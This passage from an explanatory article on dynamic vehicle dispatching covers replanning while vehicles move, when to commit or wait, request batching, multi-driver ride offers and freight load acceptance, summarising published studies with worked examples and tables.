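| 6 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 60 | 35% | 33% | 32% |

For six drivers, this gives an average of 3.6 vans ahead, which is slightly better than the two-choice rule, and the drivers don't need to communicate. In Dahlin's simulations, the method matched the shortest-queue rule when information was fresh and did up to 60% better than existing methods when it was moderately old. With very old information, the method became almost the same as choosing at random. But it needs good estimates of the arrival rate and the age of the reports. If the company expects two drivers and 12 arrive, most will still go to station A.

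These rules also depend on people following them. Mitzenmacher simulated a system in which most jobs went to the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, but some went to the shortest queue on the whole board. The table shows the average time jobs in each group took at λ = 0.9.

| Age of the information | Share that use the whole board | Time for those using the whole board | Time for those choosing between two |
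|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 unit | 25% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 units | 1% | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 10 units | 25% | 10.9 | 8.2 |

A job benefits from breaking the rule when the information is fairly fresh. But if the information is old and many jobs break the rule, everyone loses time, and the jobs that break it lose the most. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (2020) similarly finds that if everyone else follows Fischer and Vöcking's cautious switching, a selfish user can do better with a different strategy. A company can make its own vans follow a rule that spreads them out, but independent drivers may need a reason to do so.

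## How dispatchers replan while vehicles keep moving

Vans keep driving while a dispatcher works out a new plan, so they may have already passed some of its turns by the time it is ready. Horváth and Tamási (2024), in *A general modeling and simulation framework for dynamic vehicle routing*, therefore describe the solution to such a problem as a policy rather than a set of fixed routes. The policy is an algorithm that the dispatcher runs at each decision point to make a decision based on the current situation.

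### One replanning cycle

Suppose a van is driving at 30 km/h, or 500 metres a minute, when an order comes in at 10:20:00. The planning software needs 60 seconds. One cycle has five steps:

1. Freeze the commitments. The van keeps the parcels on board and follows its current route until the new plan is ready.
2. Predict where each vehicle will be at 10:21:00. This van will be 500 metres farther along its route.
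3. Solve for everything else, starting each route from the predicted position.
4. Check that the vehicles are roughly where the software expected and that the new plan still works.
5. Release the plan to the drivers.

The new plan cannot use a turn-off 400 metres ahead, because the van will pass it after 48 seconds, before the computation finishes. If the software planned from the van's position at 10:20:00, it could choose that turn-off, and the driver would get an instruction to take a road 100 metres behind the van.

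The 500 metres cover only the minute of computation. If the position was already 30 seconds old at 10:20:00, and the driver needs 20 seconds to read the message, the new plan should start 110 seconds, or about 920 metres, along the route from the last reported position. A longer computation may find a better plan, but it leaves less of the route to improve. With a ten-minute computation, the software can't change anything in the next 5 km.

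The prediction can also be wrong. If traffic is light and the van averages 40 km/h, it covers 667 metres in the minute and passes the turn-off at 600 metres that the new plan relies on. If it gets stuck at a traffic light, it can still take the turn-off but may reach the customer too late. Leaving only that van on its old route is not always enough, because if the plan moves a job from van A to van B and B misses its turn-off, A may have to keep the job. The software therefore has to accept or reject both changes together.

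### Planning far ahead and fixing little

Dispatch software can plan much further ahead than it commits. In rolling-horizon planning, it plans the next few hours, releases only the first part of the plan, and replans the rest when new information comes in.

Planning more than one stop ahead can change which stop comes first. Suppose a van is free at 9:00. One customer is six minutes to the east and can wait all day, while another is ten minutes to the west and needs a visit by 9:20. If the software considers only the next stop and picks the nearest customer, the van goes east first and reaches the western customer at 9:22, two minutes late. If it considers both stops, the van goes west first and arrives on time, although it drives four minutes longer. Even when the software plans both stops, the dispatcher only has to commit to the first.

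*Taxi Dispatch with Real-Time Sensing Data in Metropolitan Areas* (Miao, Han and colleagues, 2016) describes software that uses a rolling horizon to send empty taxis to districts where it predicts demand. In each period, the software collects every taxi's position and occupancy, then predicts requests over several periods. It also predicts where each taxi will be at the end of a period, because that determines which districts the taxi can reach in the next one. After sending instructions, it waits for new positions and solves the problem again.

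In tests on San Francisco taxi records, this cut the distance driven without passengers by 52%. However, the comparison was with what the city's taxis actually did, so most of the saving may have come simply from coordinating the taxis.

A dispatcher needs to tell a driver only the next stop. *Impact of Online Tracking on a Vehicle Routing Problem* (Respen, Zufferey and Potvin, 2014) describes how this works in *Parallel Tabu Search for Real-Time Vehicle Routing and Dispatching* (Gendreau, Guertin and colleagues, 1999), a study of courier services. Drivers learn their next destination only when they reach their current customer. Meanwhile, the software keeps improving the plan. When a vehicle reaches a customer or a new request comes in, the software takes the best plan so far, updates it with the new information, and starts a new search. It can rearrange the later stops freely because drivers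 haven't been told about them yet.

### A benchmark with ten-minute updates

Huawei, the Chinese communications company, moves cargo between hundreds of factories and can't predict most of the orders. *Introduction to The Dynamic Pickup and Delivery Problem Benchmark* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents a public test built from 30 days of the company's records. In a 2021 competition, 152 teams attempted it. The problems range from 50 orders and five trucks to 4,000 orders and 100 trucks, and each order is due within four hours. The score depends on lateness and distance, but lateness counts far more.

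The simulator divides the day into 144 ten-minute intervals. At the start of each, it gives the planning software the latest information on trucks and orders, and the software has up to ten minutes to return a plan. Hao and colleagues warn that if the software takes a long time, the trucks' situation may change so much that the plan no longer fits.

A rule limits this problem by preventing the software from changing a truck's destination before the truck arrives. The software can still change what the truck will pick up there.

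*A cost function approximation method for dynamic vehicle routing* (Horváth, Kis and Györgyi, 2024) follows one truck through a cycle. At minute 40, the truck is carrying a delivery to factory 3 and is then due to collect an order at factory 4 and take it to factory 5. A new order has just come in, from factory 6 to factory 5, and the software adds it to the truck's route.

| Stop | Arrival in the old plan | Arrival in the new plan |
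|---|---|---|
| Factory 3 (fixed) | Minute 50 | Minute 50 |
| Factory 6 (new pickup) | – | Minute 64 |
| Factory 4 (pickup) | Minute 64 | Minute 78 |
| Factory 5 (delivery) | Minute 78 | Minute 92 |

The next update comes at minute 50, when the truck has just reached factory 3. The truck will leave at minute 53, probably before the next computation finishes, so factory 6 is now fixed too. Otherwise the truck might have to wait at factory 3 for its next destination. But the software may still give the new order to another truck, in which case this truck has to drive to factory 6 anyway.

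Updating every ten minutes also delays the response to new orders. Horváth and colleagues let their software search for up to nine minutes, so an order that just misses an update may wait almost 19 minutes, about 8% of the four hours allowed, before it enters a released plan. Faster methods can use shorter intervals. The software in *Dynamic Pickup-and-Delivery for Collaborative Platforms with Time-Dependent Travel and Crowdshipping* (2024) assigns and schedules requests within one minute, for a fleet that includes members of the public who carry parcels for part of the day.

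More frequent updates help only if dispatchers can still change the plan. Horváth and colleagues measured each truck's *committed time*, the period that the next decision can no longer affect. The truck at minute 40 has a committed time of 13 minutes, because it will be busy at factory 3 until minute 53. On a problem with 4,000 orders and 100 trucks, the average committed time was sometimes more than an hour and a half. For seven and a half hours of the day, between 34 and 48 trucks were queuing for a loading dock, and some had to wait more than six hours. Replanning every minute would hardly have helped these trucks, because they could not leave.

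When Horváth and colleagues added a penalty for waiting to the software, it sent fewer trucks to the same factories. No more than ten trucks waited at once, and the average committed time never exceeded 46 minutes. On the largest problems, the penalty improved the average score by about 60%. It made little difference with 50 trucks or fewer, probably because queues were rarer.

With a second penalty for leaving trucks idle, their method scored 54% better on average than the best earlier method. The largest problems dominate that average, and that earlier method did better on several groups of problems with five or 20 trucks.

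### Diverting a vehicle

The benchmark does not allow diversion, which means redirecting a vehicle before it reaches its current destination. Ulmer, Heilig and Voß (2017) give an example of diversion in *On the Value and Challenge of Real-Time Information in Dynamic Dispatching*. At minute 120 of a six-hour shift, a vehicle is on its way to a customer it should reach at minute 145. Another customer near the vehicle has requested a visit. The vehicle can turn off, serve that customer at minute 130 and reach the original one at minute 165. The detour adds 20 minutes, but the vehicle still gets back to the depot 100 minutes before the shift ends.

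Ichoua, Gendreau and Potvin (2000), in *Diversion Issues in Real-Time Vehicle Dispatching*, tested diversion on a simulated courier service. They compared the 1999 method, in which drivers always finish their current trip, with a version that could divert vehicles to new requests. The 1999 method uses tabu search, which improves a plan through many small changes and temporarily forbids undoing recent ones, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same plans. Diversion brought savings, which Respen and colleagues describe as substantial.

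A dispatcher must decide quickly whether to divert a vehicle, because every second takes it farther from the new customer or closer to its old destination. Ulmer and colleagues did most of the computation before the shift, simulating a million days to learn how valuable spare time is at each point in the shift. During the shift, their software took less than a millisecond to decide whether to accept a request and where to fit it in.

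### When to start a new plan

Ulmer and colleagues also compared three events that can start a new plan.

| The dispatcher replans when | What this allows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A new request arrives | Diverting a vehicle at once | The chance to compare the request with others that arrive soon after |
| A vehicle finishes a stop | Choosing among all the requests since the last stop | Any chance to divert the vehicle between stops |
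| A fixed interval has passed | Comparing several requests and diverting the vehicle | Anything that needs a response before the next update |

The simulations covered one vehicle driving at 15 km/h under 108 combinations of conditions, with 10,000 shifts for each. The combinations differed in the number of customers, the size of the area and the share of requests that came in during the shift. The vehicle could not serve everyone, so the software had to accept or reject each mid-shift request.

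Vehicles served 58.3% of late requests when the dispatcher replanned at each request and 58.2% when it replanned at each stop. Replanning at each request let them serve 0.8% to 4.6% more requests than replanning at fixed intervals of five to 30 minutes, and longer intervals did worse. Fixed intervals were best in only one of the 108 cases.

The first two rules differed little overall, but each worked better under different conditions. Replanning at each request worked better when customers were far apart and few requests came in during the shift, because a diversion could save a long drive and waiting for more requests gained little. Replanning at each stop worked better when customers lived in clusters and many requests came in late, because the software could compare several requests and choose the ones that fitted together. Dispatchers sometimes delay a decision on purpose for the same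 reason.

These results probably make frequent replanning look better than it is. The plans were ready almost instantly, travel times were certain, and diverting the driver had no penalty beyond the extra travel. With a fleet, a single request could also change several routes.

A van stuck in traffic does not trigger a new plan if the dispatcher replans only when a request comes in or a van finishes a stop. Replanning at a fixed interval would catch the delay eventually, but the dispatcher can also watch for lateness directly.

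### Reacting to a late vehicle

Respen and colleagues describe three systems that replan while vehicles keep moving. In the first, the dispatcher can talk to drivers only when they are with a customer. If a van is too late, the software gives its next customer to another van, but the first driver doesn't know and keeps going, so both vans may arrive at the same address.

The second system can divert vans, and it looks up their positions when a request comes in or a van fails to arrive on time. The third tracks every van continuously. Suppose heavy traffic will stretch a five-minute trip to ten. The second system detects the delay after five minutes, when the van has not arrived. The third detects after one minute that the van has covered only a tenth of the distance. Even at normal speed, the rest of the trip will take another 4.5 minutes, so the van will be late. The dispatcher finds out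 four minutes earlier and can send another van.

Respen and colleagues compared the second and third systems on problems with 100 customers, measuring cost as travel time plus lateness. The first column shows the standard deviation of the random delays, in the same units as travel times. The last two columns show how often moving a late van's next customer to another van would reduce the cost, when half the requests were known in advance.

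| Size of delays | Extra cost without tracking, scattered customers | Extra cost without tracking, clustered customers | Moves worth making, scattered customers | Moves worth making, clustered customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 9% | 7% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 1.4% | 16% | 7% |
| 16 | 20.9% | 2.4% | 46% | 13% |
| 32 | 30.0% | 5.7% | 65% | 26% |

Tracking helped much less when customers were in clusters, because a van that could take over was often in another cluster.

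The software did best when it evaluated a change as soon as it predicted any lateness. With the smallest delays and scattered customers, it evaluated about 53 moves per run and made only about five, but these still cut the cost by about 6% compared with never moving a customer. So a dispatcher may benefit from checking the plan often even if the plan rarely changes.

The simulation spread each delay evenly along the road, which made early signs of lateness unusually reliable. In a real city, a van may lose a minute at one traffic light and make up some of it later, so a tracking system that reacted to every delay would raise more false alarms.

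### Travellers who ask and servers that notify

Public transport passengers also replan on the move, but they can act on a new plan only at stops. *Dynamic Replanning for Improved Public Transport Routing* (Abuaisha, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that replanning just before each stop is therefore enough.

In one example, a passenger leaves at 8:00 on a vehicle that will reach the destination at 8:40. A faster service leaves another stop at 8:00, too early for the passenger to catch it along the way. If that service runs ten minutes late, the passenger can change to it and arrive at 8:25. A passenger who looked for a new route only when their own journey was delayed would miss this chance.

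Abuaisha and colleagues compared two ways of finding such routes. In the *pull* approach, passengers ask a server for a new route before every stop, and the server searches the whole updated timetable each time. In the *push* approach, the server works out which parts of the timetable could matter to a passenger and sends them to the passenger's phone. The phone then receives updates for those parts and looks for better routes itself.

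The passenger's expected arrival time determines which parts of the timetable matter. If the passenger is due to arrive at 8:40, a bus that reaches an interchange at 8:30 can't get them there sooner when the fastest trip from the interchange takes 15 minutes. The phone can ignore that bus unless the passenger's journey runs late, in which case the server may have to send a larger part of the timetable.

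The push approach was about ten times faster and could handle 10 to 20 times as many queries. Replanning at every stop saved an average of 5 to 30 minutes per journey compared with fixed plans and other ways of dealing with delays. Passengers could get the same saving without the push approach by asking for a new plan before every stop, but most would probably forget or not bother.

### The cost of replanning too often

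If a dispatcher acts on every small improvement, its plans may keep changing for no good reason. Suppose a 4 p.m. pickup would add 12 minutes to either of two vans' routes. Every minute, the software uses current traffic to estimate the added time for each van, with a standard error of one minute, and gives the pickup to the van with the lower estimate. If the errors are independent, the pickup changes vans about 30 times an hour.

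The software could instead move the pickup only when the other van looks at least three minutes better. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 minutes, so the chance of a move is

Φ(−3 / 1.41) = 1.7%

per estimate, or about once an hour. Errors in traffic estimates usually last longer than a minute, so a real system would change its mind less often under either rule. The threshold also has a cost, because the software will ignore real savings of less than three minutes.

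Unlike this threshold, the lateness limit that Respen and colleagues tested determined when the software considered a change. The software then made any change that reduced the cost, however slightly. With the largest delays and scattered customers, it moved about 50 customers per run. Each move affects at least two drivers, but the simulation did not count the confusion this might cause.

Changes to later stops do little harm while they exist only in the software. They become a problem when drivers can see their whole route and plan breaks around it, or when the company has told a customer which driver to expect. Changing the current destination is worse, because a van that turns round after a minute has driven 500 metres for nothing and must drive them again in the other direction. The next plan rightly leaves out the distance already driven, which can't be undone, so several diversions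 that each appear to shorten the route can together lengthen it. The benchmark's rule against changing destinations prevents this, but it also rules out useful diversions.

Frequent replanning also uses computing power, and Ulmer and colleagues note that companies increasingly pay cloud providers for it. A more serious problem is that the planner may not finish before it has to start again. Suppose orders arrive at random, on average every 40 seconds, and the software restarts a 60-second computation each time. The chance that a computation finishes is e^(−60/40), or 22%. Including restarts, completing one takes about 2 minutes 20 seconds on average, and a van at 30 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time.

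When something interrupts its search, the 1999 courier system keeps the best plan found so far. But interruptions still reduce the quality of its plans. According to Respen and colleagues, the system did better than simple rules only when its searches could run long enough between interruptions.

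## How dispatchers choose when to commit

A dispatcher with a good plan has to choose when to release each part of it. Committing early gives the driver a head start, while waiting lets the dispatcher use information that arrives in the meantime but leaves less time to carry out the plan.

### One customer, three policies

Suppose a customer calls when vehicle A is free and 10 minutes away. Vehicle B is only 4 minutes away but is busy. There is a 40% chance that B will be free in three minutes. Otherwise it will be busy for the next hour. The dispatcher can:

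- commit to A now
- wait three minutes, then send B if it is free and A if it is not
- send A provisionally, so that A sets off now but B takes over if it becomes free

| Policy | Arrival if B becomes free (40%) | Arrival if B stays busy (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Wait | 7 min | 13 min | 10.6 min |
| Send A provisionally | 7 min | 10 min | 8.8 min |

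Compared with committing to A, holding off saves the customer three minutes if B becomes free and adds three if it doesn't, so it shortens the average wait only if B is more likely than not to become free. Sending A provisionally keeps the customer's wait to 10 minutes or less.

But switching has a cost. A's driver has driven for three minutes for nothing, and may have missed another job. If the dispatcher considers this as bad as c extra minutes of waiting for the customer, the average becomes

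0.4 × (7 + c) + 0.6 × 10 = 8.8 + 0.4c

This is less than 10 only if c is below 3 minutes, the time a switch saves. After three minutes, A is still 7 minutes from the customer and B is 4 minutes away. The limit does not depend on the 40%, because the saving and c both apply only when the dispatcher switches.

Late reports lower the limit on how long a worthwhile switch can take. If the news that B is free arrives a minute later, A is only 6 minutes away by then, and switching saves time only if the switch itself takes less than 2 minutes.

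Some dispatch models don't allow reassignment, so the dispatcher can only commit or wait. *JointMatch* (2026), which matches passengers with shared cars, never reassigns a car that is already on its way to a pickup.

### What makes waiting pay

The next table assumes that a switch costs 2 minutes and changes one other number at a time.

| Situation | Commit to A | Wait | Send A provisionally |
|---|---|---|---|
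| As above | 10 min | 10.6 min | 9.6 min |
| B may be free after one minute instead of three | 10 min | 8.6 min | 8.8 min |
| B has a 70% chance of becoming free | 10 min | 8.8 min | 9.3 min |

Waiting is best when switching carries a large penalty and the information will either arrive quickly or probably change the decision. If switching carried no penalty, sending A provisionally would be best in all three rows.

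Waiting is also better when it barely inconveniences the customer. Suppose the vehicle is collecting a parcel that will not be ready for 13 minutes. The vehicle arrives in time under all three policies, so the dispatcher can compare driving time instead. Committing to A takes 10 minutes of driving, sending A provisionally takes 8.8 on average, and waiting takes 7.6.

### Waiting at a stop

A van that is ahead of schedule can wait where it is or drive on and wait at the next customer. *The Meal Delivery Routing Problem* (Reyes, Erera and colleagues, 2018) describes four strategies that Mitrović-Minić and Laporte tested for such vans.

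| Strategy | When the van leaves |
|---|---|
| Drive first | As early as possible |
| Wait first | As late as possible |
| Dynamic wait | Early within a cluster of stops, as late as possible for the next cluster |
| Advanced dynamic wait | Early within a cluster, and a little before the last moment for the next cluster |

To find the last moment a van can leave, the software has to work backwards from every later deadline. Suppose the next customer is 20 minutes away and needs a visit by 11:00. The van could leave as late as 10:40 if that were its only job. But the stop there takes five minutes, and another customer 25 minutes farther on needs a visit by 11:10. The van therefore has to reach the next customer by 10:40 and leave by 10:20.

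If the van is free at 10:00, it can wait 20 minutes for a request near its current stop. After that it has no time to spare, and a five-minute traffic jam will make it late for the second customer. Reyes and colleagues report that waiting as long as possible tends to give more efficient routes than driving first, but the fleet may run out of vehicles to meet its deadlines, and that the advanced strategy did best.

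They expect such strategies to matter less for meals, because a courier with more work to do rarely has a reason to stand idle. The main question is how long the courier should wait at the restaurant.

### Collecting requests into batches

A dispatcher can also hold several requests and assign them together. Suppose passenger P is 2 minutes from driver 1 and 3 minutes from driver 2. If the dispatcher sends driver 1 immediately and passenger Q calls 20 seconds later, Q has to take driver 2, who is 8 minutes away. The two pickups take 10 minutes in total. Driver 1 was a minute from Q, so if the dispatcher had waited 20 seconds, it could have sent driver 1 to Q and driver 2 to P, cutting the total to 4 minutes.

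Many companies collect requests for a fixed time or until a fixed number are waiting. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When to Match*, propose a rule that adapts to demand, called cost balancing:

1. Add up the cost of everyone's waiting since the last match. Call this W.
2. Work out the cost M of the best match available now.
3. Make the match as soon as M ≤ αW, then set W back to zero.

The number α sets how much waiting the rule allows before it makes a match. Suppose α is 1, and each waiting passenger or driver adds 1 unit a minute to the waiting total, W. One passenger and one driver are waiting, and the driver is 8 minutes away, which counts as 8 units. W grows by 2 units a minute, so it would reach 8 and the rule would match them after 4 minutes. But suppose a second driver, only 5 minutes away, appears after 2 minutes. W is then 4 and starts growing by 3 units a minute, so it reaches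 5 in another 20 seconds, and the rule sends the second driver.

In a rush, more people are waiting, so W rises faster and the rule makes matches sooner. It needs no forecast of demand.

Liu and colleagues prove that with α = 1 the rule's total cost is at most twice that of a planner who knows every future arrival. The proof compares the two match by match. The rule never makes a match until the waiting cost W is at least the matching cost M, so each match costs at most 2W in total. If the planner makes the same-numbered match later, it has had at least as many people waiting throughout, so its waiting cost is at least W. If the planner makes it earlier, it has had no more people to choose from, so its matching cost is at least M. That matching cost is also at least W, because otherwise the rule would have matched sooner. In both cases, the rule's cost is at most twice the planner's.

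No rule can guarantee a lower multiple without knowing the future or using randomness. Matching at once, or after a fixed time, can be arbitrarily worse. The proof assumes that nobody gives up waiting, but passengers often do.

Another test of the rule used records of food deliveries. Every rule was tuned on 716 batches and compared on another 179, with travel times estimated by a model trained on real deliveries. Delay here means lateness relative to the promised time, and delivery time includes the wait before dispatch.

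| Rule | Average delay per driver | Average delivery time per order |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch at once | 284 s | 361 s |
| Wait for a fixed time | 176 s | 361 s |
| Wait for a fixed number of orders and drivers | 123 s | 337 s |
| Cost balancing | 105 s | 331 s |

Waiting for the right moment shortened the whole delivery by half a minute compared with dispatching at once, but this benefit depends on the routes drivers actually take. When Liu and colleagues assumed that drivers always take the best route, dispatching at once gave the shortest delivery time, 359 seconds against 367 for cost balancing.

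A shared-ride passenger may not have to wait for a match before leaving. In *On-Trip Matching and Pricing for Shared Rides* (2026), riders without a partner at the end of a batch leave alone, but the software can still match them with someone during the trip. Sending the car fixes the departure time but leaves the choice of a second passenger open.

### Learning how long each request should wait

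A batch normally makes every request wait for the same moment. Ke, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let software choose a separate delay for each passenger. At short intervals, it repeats four steps:

1. Count the waiting passengers and idle drivers in each part of the city, and predict how many more will appear.
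2. For each passenger, estimate the pickup time if the software made the matches now.
3. Decide whether each passenger enters the current round of matching or waits for the next one.
4. Match the passengers who entered with drivers so that the total pickup time is as short as possible.

The software learns the third step by trial and error in a simulator. It receives a fixed reward for each match, minus the pickup time, so waiting is worthwhile if a closer driver is likely to become available.

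Ke and colleagues tested this in a simulator based on four weeks of data from DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Compared with matching everyone immediately, the best version cut the average pickup time by 12.93%, while the share of passengers who got a driver fell by 0.46%. The improvement in pickup time depended heavily on the learning method, since two others reduced it by less than 1.5%.

Pickup time starts when the passenger gets a driver, so it leaves out the delay that the software added. The passenger's total wait must therefore have fallen by less than the pickup time did. In a smaller test with artificial data, the settings that cut pickup times most also left the most passengers without a driver. The most extreme setting cut pickup times by 18% and left 5.6% of passengers without one.

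*GenMatch* (2026) describes a related ride-hailing system, D2SN, that chooses matches one at a time and can also choose to hold.

### Leaving a parcel for a later van

A delivery company can postpone a parcel without keeping any van waiting. Horváth and Tamási note that in some same-day delivery problems the route is fixed once a van leaves the depot, and the dispatcher replans only when it returns. In these problems, loading a parcel commits the dispatcher for the whole trip.

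Suppose a parcel is due by 16:00 and vans leave at 10:00, 12:00 and 14:00. Taking the parcel at 10:00 would add 30 minutes of driving. There is a 50% chance that someone on the same street will order something before noon. If they do, the noon van will already be going there, and the parcel will add only 5 minutes. Waiting until noon therefore saves 12.5 minutes of driving on average.

The risk is that the later vans will be full. If the company considers a missed deadline as bad as 200 minutes of driving, postponing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of missing the deadline by less than 12.5/200, or about 6 percentage points. The dispatcher can repeat the comparison at noon, but must send the parcel by 14:00 because no later van can deliver it on time.

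A postponed decision also needs a set time for reconsidering it, which Horváth and Tamási call a self-imposed decision point. If no new order or returning van has prompted a decision by then, the software makes one anyway. Without this rule, a parcel could miss its last van because no event prompted the software to decide.

### Committing in two stages

Meal delivery allows a compromise between committing and waiting, because the courier can set off for the restaurant before the dispatcher decides exactly what to put in the bag. Reyes and colleagues, some of whom worked at the American delivery company Grubhub, built this into their software. Every five minutes, it groups orders from the same restaurant into bundles and tentatively matches each bundle with a courier. It then decides how much of each match to release:

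- If the courier can reach the restaurant and the food will be ready before the next update, the software makes a final commitment.
- If the courier will be free before the next update but cannot reach the restaurant by then, the software sends the courier there without fixing the whole bundle.
- If the courier will still be busy at the next update, the software releases nothing.
- If any order has already been ready for longer than a set limit, the software makes a final commitment anyway.

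Suppose the software runs at 12:00 and matches an order with an idle courier 8 minutes from the restaurant, who sets off immediately. At 12:05 the courier is still 3 minutes away, so the software can add another order from the same restaurant. A courier who is busy until 12:07 gets no instruction at 12:00, because waiting until 12:05 to decide will not delay the food.

Here, unlike in the provisional policy above, the software cannot take the first order away from the courier. It can only add orders and change the delivery sequence. Reyes and colleagues chose this restriction partly because couriers might reject urgent jobs if their assignments kept changing.

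The rule was compared with one that fixed the whole bundle as soon as the courier set off, on 240 test problems based on real orders from several cities.

| Average | Two-stage commitment | Single-stage commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Orders not delivered | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Time from order to delivery | 32.7 min | 33.0 min |
| Time the food waited for a courier | 1.9 min | 2.5 min |
| Orders per bundle | 1.09 | 1.04 |
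| Cost per order | $11.42 | $11.36 |

The two-stage rule halved the number of undelivered orders but hardly changed the delivery time. It helped most when there were many orders per courier, because the company was then short of couriers and adding an order to an existing trip meant it didn't need another one.

On 16 small test problems, better timing could not have shortened the average delivery by much more than a minute. Reyes and colleagues compared their software with a planner that knew every order in advance. The planner's deliveries took 30.7 minutes on average, against 31.9 for the software. There may have been more room for improvement on the largest problems.

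Holding orders for longer had mixed results. Running the software every five minutes instead of every two cut how long food waited from 2.5 minutes to 2.0. However, the two-minute version also looked less far ahead, and when it looked further, it did about as well as the five-minute version. Considering food that would be ready up to 20 minutes ahead, instead of 10, made the bundles larger but slowed the average delivery by 25 seconds. A bundle cannot leave until its last meal is ready, so the other meals get cold.

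### Offering one ride to several drivers

A ride-hailing company faces another uncertainty, because drivers can refuse a ride. If the company asks one driver at a time, each refusal delays the passenger. Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, studied what happens when Lyft offers the same ride to several drivers at once. If more than one accepts, the company has to choose between them:

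- Under *first acceptance*, the ride goes to whoever accepts first.
- Under *best acceptance*, the company waits for the other answers and picks the best driver who accepted. It can stop early if the top-ranked driver says yes.

Suppose a driver 4 minutes away accepts after 6 seconds, and a driver 2 minutes away accepts after 15 seconds. A car reaches the passenger after 4 minutes 6 seconds under first acceptance and after 2 minutes 15 seconds under best acceptance. This looks like an ideal case for waiting, since it could save almost two minutes and adds only 9 seconds if the closer driver refuses.

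But best acceptance keeps more drivers out of use, because the other drivers have to wait too and cannot receive another offer while one is pending. To measure the overall effect, the researchers simulated 25 minutes of a weekday afternoon, using Lyft's records of requests and drivers in an American city. Drivers took between 3 and 21 seconds to answer, and each unmatched passenger had a 1% chance of giving up every three seconds. Matches scored higher when the driver was closer.

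When the company offered each ride to one driver at a time, a passenger waited about 43 seconds for a match, and the company made just under 260 matches. Offering each ride to up to three drivers and taking the first acceptance cut the wait to about 39 seconds, increased the number of matches, and improved their average score.

The choice between first and best acceptance mattered much less than asking several drivers. Across 56 combinations of settings, best acceptance always gave a higher average score, but only by 0.007 on a scale where a typical match scored about 0.65. It also added about one second to the wait, and the company made 0.6 fewer matches on average. Asking three drivers was enough to get most of the benefit of asking several.

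The researchers also tried a compromise in which the company chooses after a set number of drivers accept. With three drivers, waiting for a second acceptance instead of taking the first clearly raised the average score, but passengers waited longer and the company made fewer matches.

Over the full 25 minutes, a method that chose slightly worse sets of drivers at each step often did better than choosing the best set each time, because it kept more good drivers free for later passengers. Each offer ties up a driver for only a few seconds, but the time adds up over many offers.

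These results assume that drivers accept as often as before, which may not be true. Under best acceptance, a driver can accept a ride, wait, and then lose it to someone else. If drivers became 40% less likely to accept, most of the benefit of asking several at once would disappear. First acceptance disappoints fewer drivers this way because the company can withdraw the other offers immediately. But it rewards drivers for accepting before they have read the details, and some may cancel afterwards. The simulation did not include cancellations.

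### Accepting a load that ties up a truck

When a customer offers a load, a trucking company often has only seconds to accept or refuse it. Accepting commits a truck until it makes the delivery, which can take a day or more, and the truck may end up somewhere with little other work.

Suppose a company has one free truck at 7 a.m. and can earn $600 by accepting a load now. Prices rise at 8 a.m., when there is a 70% chance of a load that would earn $1,000. Waiting earns $700 on average, so the company should refuse the first load. With a second free truck, it could accept the first load and still have a truck available at 8 a.m.

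*Latency-Aware Bid Acceptance under Operational Feasibility* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) introduces FreightBidBench, a public benchmark for such decisions. It simulates a fleet for three days, with prices 50% higher from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The software has to allow for pickup times, limits on drivers' hours and delays in loading yards, and it cannot cancel a load after accepting it.

Chandrasekaran compared a quick formula with a slower method that simulates what might happen after accepting and after refusing. A mixed method starts with the formula, but runs the simulation if the two options score nearly the same or if at most two trucks are free in the area. The mixed method ran the simulation for about 45% of decisions when truck supply was tight and 60% when trucks were scarce. The table shows each method's profit as a share of the slower method's profit.

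| Supply of trucks | Best simple rule | Quick formula | Mixed method | Time per decision, mixed | Time per decision, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild shortage | 100.1% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 8 ms | 50 ms |
| Tight | 91.0% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 13 ms | 32 ms |
| Scarce | 86.5% | 89.3% | 98.0% | 12 ms | 21 ms |

Deliberating longer helped most when trucks were scarce, because accepting the wrong load left no truck for a better one. With plenty of trucks, a simple rule did just as well. In a test with only 12 loads, the best possible policy was to accept every load a truck could carry, and deliberating longer earned 10% less.

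All of these methods answered within a small fraction of a second, and the benchmark does not penalize slower answers. It therefore measures how much profit a company gives up by deciding more quickly, but not how many loads it would lose by deciding too slowly. Those losses would matter more for a language-model agent that reasons for half a minute while a competitor accepts the load.

### Early promises

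A dispatcher who puts off every commitment may lose customers and drivers, because both need to make plans. A customer wants to know when the van will come, and a driver wants to know where to go next.

Much of this conflict disappears if the dispatcher promises a time instead of a vehicle. In the example with vehicles A and B, the dispatcher can promise an arrival within 10 minutes and still send A provisionally, because the customer will get a vehicle by then either way. A dispatcher who waits can promise only 13 minutes, though the average is 10.6. An early promise therefore makes waiting less attractive but does not rule out switching.

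The company can also promise later delivery, which gives the dispatcher more time to wait and combine orders, but some customers may order elsewhere. Arslan, Sharif Azadeh and colleagues (2022) describe a meal platform that temporarily shows longer delivery times in some areas while directing couriers to areas that need more of them.

Drivers need a different kind of guarantee, about which work they will keep. Couriers in the two-stage system know which restaurant to go to and which order they will certainly carry, though the dispatcher may add others. A Lyft driver can lose a ride even after accepting it. If such changes make drivers less willing to accept work, the dispatcher should include that effect in the penalty for switching. In the first example, immediate commitment was the better choice whenever that penalty exceeded three minutes.

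Sometimes the customer needs to know exactly which vehicle is coming. A passenger who uses a wheelchair may need a van with a ramp, and a hospital may have to prepare for a particular ambulance crew. In these cases, committing early is part of the service, and a slightly faster vehicle that becomes available later may be of no use.

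## Checking that a plan still holds at the moment of action

Some time passes between an agent's last check of the facts and its action, however late it commits. If something changes in between, the action can go wrong even though the agent checked first. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Suppose an agent has to add a product to a shared price list:

1. At 10:00:00 the agent reads the file, which lists 20 prices.
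2. At 10:00:20 a colleague corrects one of the prices and saves the file.
3. At 10:00:40 the agent saves its own version, with 21 prices.

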